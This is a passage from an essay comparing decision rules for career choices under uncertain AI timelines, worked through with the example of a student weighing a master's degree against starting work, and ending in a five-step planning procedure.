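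Three years later, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd said that a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive makes up for the lost year of work in four or five years. He concluded that such training is worthwhile even for people with a five-year horizon. But his calculation leaves out the leverage he had raised with Lawsen. If work done during the training year would have had three times the leverage of work in later years, making up the loss takes fifteen years.

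Levin's rule avoids planning for a single date and makes people state their leverage. But he calls the leverage-weighted result "the key timeline", so people may quote it as a forecast. His two weights may also overlap. A decision is important partly because people can still influence it, so if Greenblatt's shares already reflect that, the multiplier counts some of the leverage twice.

### Planning for the 30th percentile

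A much quicker rule, from Delaney, is to plan for the date by which you think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. The master's student's two options break even at the end of 2033, so she only has to decide whether her 30th percentile falls before or after that.

On Greenblatt's forecast, it falls around spring 2029. By then she would have just over two years of work if she skipped the degree, and about three months' worth if she took it. On Ord's forecast, it falls around the middle of 2033, and starting work is only slightly better than taking the degree.

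Choosing a percentile implies an estimate of leverage. For half of the leverage-weighted distribution to fall before the 30th percentile, the earliest 30% of cases must have about 2.3 times the leverage of the rest (0.7 / 0.3). A ratio of three corresponds to the 25th percentile, and a ratio of ten to the 9th. Levin also discounts the years after 2036, and the midpoint of his weighted distribution is the 22nd percentile of his unweighted one.

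How dangerous a person thinks AI is should affect which percentile she plans for, and an optimist can have more reason than a pessimist to plan for an early one. Delaney points out that if the overall risk of catastrophe is low, much of it may come from unusually early arrivals. Suppose the risk is 20% in the earliest fifth of cases and 5% in the rest. Each group then contributes four percentage points to the total risk, so half of all catastrophes happen before the 20th percentile, and someone who mainly wants to prevent one should plan for about then. But if catastrophe is nearly certain when AI comes early and only likely when it comes late, most of the cases where humanity survives are late ones, and her work may do more good there.

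This rule makes it harder to confuse acting with believing, because someone who says she is planning for her 30th percentile implies that she expects AI to arrive later. It also limits how far she leans towards early dates, and her plan changes when her forecast does. But a percentile is still a single date. Two people may both give a 30% chance of AI by the end of 2030, while one gives 90% by the end of 2033 and the other only 50% by 2045. Under the rule, both would skip the degree, although the first would almost certainly lose by taking it and the second has an even chance of getting its full benefit. Delaney acknowledges that the rule is very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across all timelines.

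### Choosing work that holds up on any timeline

Elmore advises choosing work that is worth doing whenever AI arrives, so the choice doesn't depend on a date. She thinks a strategy that changes every time a company releases a better model was too fragile to begin with. Her example is campaigning to pause the development of the most advanced AI.

Elmore's rule favours starting work over taking the master's, because the job is useful in every period and the degree is useless before 2029. Levin's full calculation gives the same answer, but Elmore's rule would give that answer whatever the numbers were. If only 1% of the important decisions fell before 2029 and the other shares stayed the same, the degree would score 63 to the job's 48, even with a multiplier of three, but a strict demand for robustness would still reject the degree.

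Elmore's test protects well against treating the median as a deadline and against giving up a sound project whenever forecasts move. It also suits people who don't trust their own estimates of leverage. But it can exclude the best specialised work, such as an emergency plan for the next two years or an institution that needs ten years to grow. Suppose two people each choose a robust project that does 0.4 units of good whenever AI arrives. Together they do 0.8 units. If one instead chooses a project that does 1 unit only if AI comes early, and the other chooses a project that does 1 unit only if it comes late, together they do 1 unit in either case. This second pair of projects is just as robust as the first and does more good, though neither project would pass Elmore's test.

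The rule can also hide disagreement about which work is robust. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c (2022), thought it 70% likely that national policy would not have strong positive effects if AGI came before 2030, because governments move slowly. He also leaned towards not publicising the risk in that case, because doing so might draw governments into the race. On those guesses, a public campaign for a pause would probably help more if timelines are long. Michael Dickens believes nearly the opposite, that a pause is the best answer, especially if timelines are short.

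Work that helps on every timeline can still help much more on some than on others. Clark doubted that his own list of such policies would be enough if powerful AI came early. Elmore's rule doesn't account for these differences, or for downsides that appear only if AI comes late.

### A table of actions against timelines

One of Delaney's readers proposed a table that scores actions in each period. An action that scores well in every period would be a strong choice for someone very unsure about timelines.

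Campos had made a simpler table in 2022, which sorted strategies by whether they were more promising if AI arrived before or after 2030 and gave his confidence in each placement. For earlier arrival he favoured encouraging a security mindset inside AI companies (85%), corporate governance (75%), and outreach to senior researchers and highly motivated young people (80%). For later arrival he favoured general community building (90%), building an AI safety community in China (80%) and working with national governments (65%). The percentages don't measure how much more promising a strategy is in one case than in the other, so nobody can multiply them by credences in earlier and later arrival to choose between two strategies.

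The same layout with numerical estimates can help the master's student. The first two rows below use Levin's assumptions. The row for the postponed degree also uses them, and assumes that importance is spread evenly within each period. The figures for the part-time degree are invented. The middle columns give her effectiveness, where 1 is normal.

| Option | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | Score before leverage | Score with leverage |
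|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start work in 2027 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 90 |
| Full-time degree in 2027–28 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 63 | 63 |
| Part-time degree in 2027–28 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 66 | 81 |
| Work first, full-time degree in 2029–30 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 60.5 | 90.5 |

Filling in the rows prompts her to consider more than two options. The part-time degree is best for any early multiplier between 0.6 and about 1.7. Committing now to postpone the degree does about as well as never taking it. Waiting until 2028 to decide should do better, because she will know more about AI by then.

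A table like this makes it hard to overlook the case where AI comes late, since an empty column is easy to see. But the result depends on guesses. If the part-time degree made her 20% more effective instead of 30%, its score before leverage would drop from 66 to 61.5, moving it from first place to second.

The entries also go out of date. Campos's advice against publicity applied only while governments knew little about AGI, and that time has passed. He warned that his estimates could easily change.

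Lawsen, commenting on the table, objected to describing people as having "a timeline" when a range of dates was the only defensible view. He was extremely worried about risky strategies that look good only to someone overconfident about the date. Campos agreed that funders should consider the whole range, but thought this was too demanding for individuals, and that they should instead aim to solve their part of the problem by a particular year. A target year can help someone organise a project she has already chosen, but she needs the table's other columns to choose one. Including them takes little work, since the student's table needed only four rows and some multiplication.

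### A procedure

The following steps combine the useful parts of these rules.

1. Write down your credences for at least three periods, and name the event you are forecasting. Todd's three scenarios are a reasonable start: companies automate AI research within about four years, they do it in the 2030s with slower progress afterwards, or progress stalls for a long time. Change these numbers only when you learn something about AI.
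2. On a separate line, estimate your leverage in each period for the kind of work you would actually do. Give a low and a high figure, and note whether they already allow for neglect.
3. List what each option would do in every period, including harm. Add a postponed version and a part-time version where they exist. Keep private costs apart and weight them by credence alone.
4. Adjust for what other people are doing, unless your leverage figures already include it, and for personal fit.
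5. Multiply, add up, and find the number at which the answer changes. Then write down what evidence would take you past that number, and when you will check.

On the fourth step, Tristan Cook, who commented on Lawsen's post, suggested treating short timelines as raising the standard of fit that a PhD requires. Levin's figures illustrate how far the standard might rise. Before accounting for leverage, the master's is worthwhile if it makes the student a third more effective, but afterward it has to make her twice as effective. A few people may have a degree in mind that would do that, perhaps because they can't get the job they want without it.

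The fifth step separates news that should change a plan from news that is only interesting. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Greenblatt almost doubled his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. Suppose the same news doubled the student's share of importance before 2029 from 7.5% to 15%. The multiplier at which her answer changes would fall from 2.6 to 1.2. If her own multiplier is two, she should now decide to skip the degree, but if it is three, she would have skipped it even before the news.

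She also has to choose the measurement in advance. The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts partly on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled their speed, but the evidence he cited ranged from 1.04 times normal speed in a METR study, which METR thought was too low, to an average of 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Someone who plans to reconsider "when AI doubles the speed of programming" would already have to do so going by the survey, but not going by the study.

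Switching from urgent work to slower work later is easier than the reverse, so she should require less evidence to move towards urgent work than away from it. But Lawsen observes that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one, which makes enrolling less of a commitment than it looks.

The student who starts work in January 2027 could set her review for autumn 2028, when applications for the following year are open. On Levin's figures, she would lose 12.5 points and gain 13 by taking the degree in 2029 and 2030, so she should need only fairly modest evidence to decide. She might resolve now to leave her job and apply only if METR's time horizons have been doubling more slowly for a year and the leading companies still depend on human researchers.
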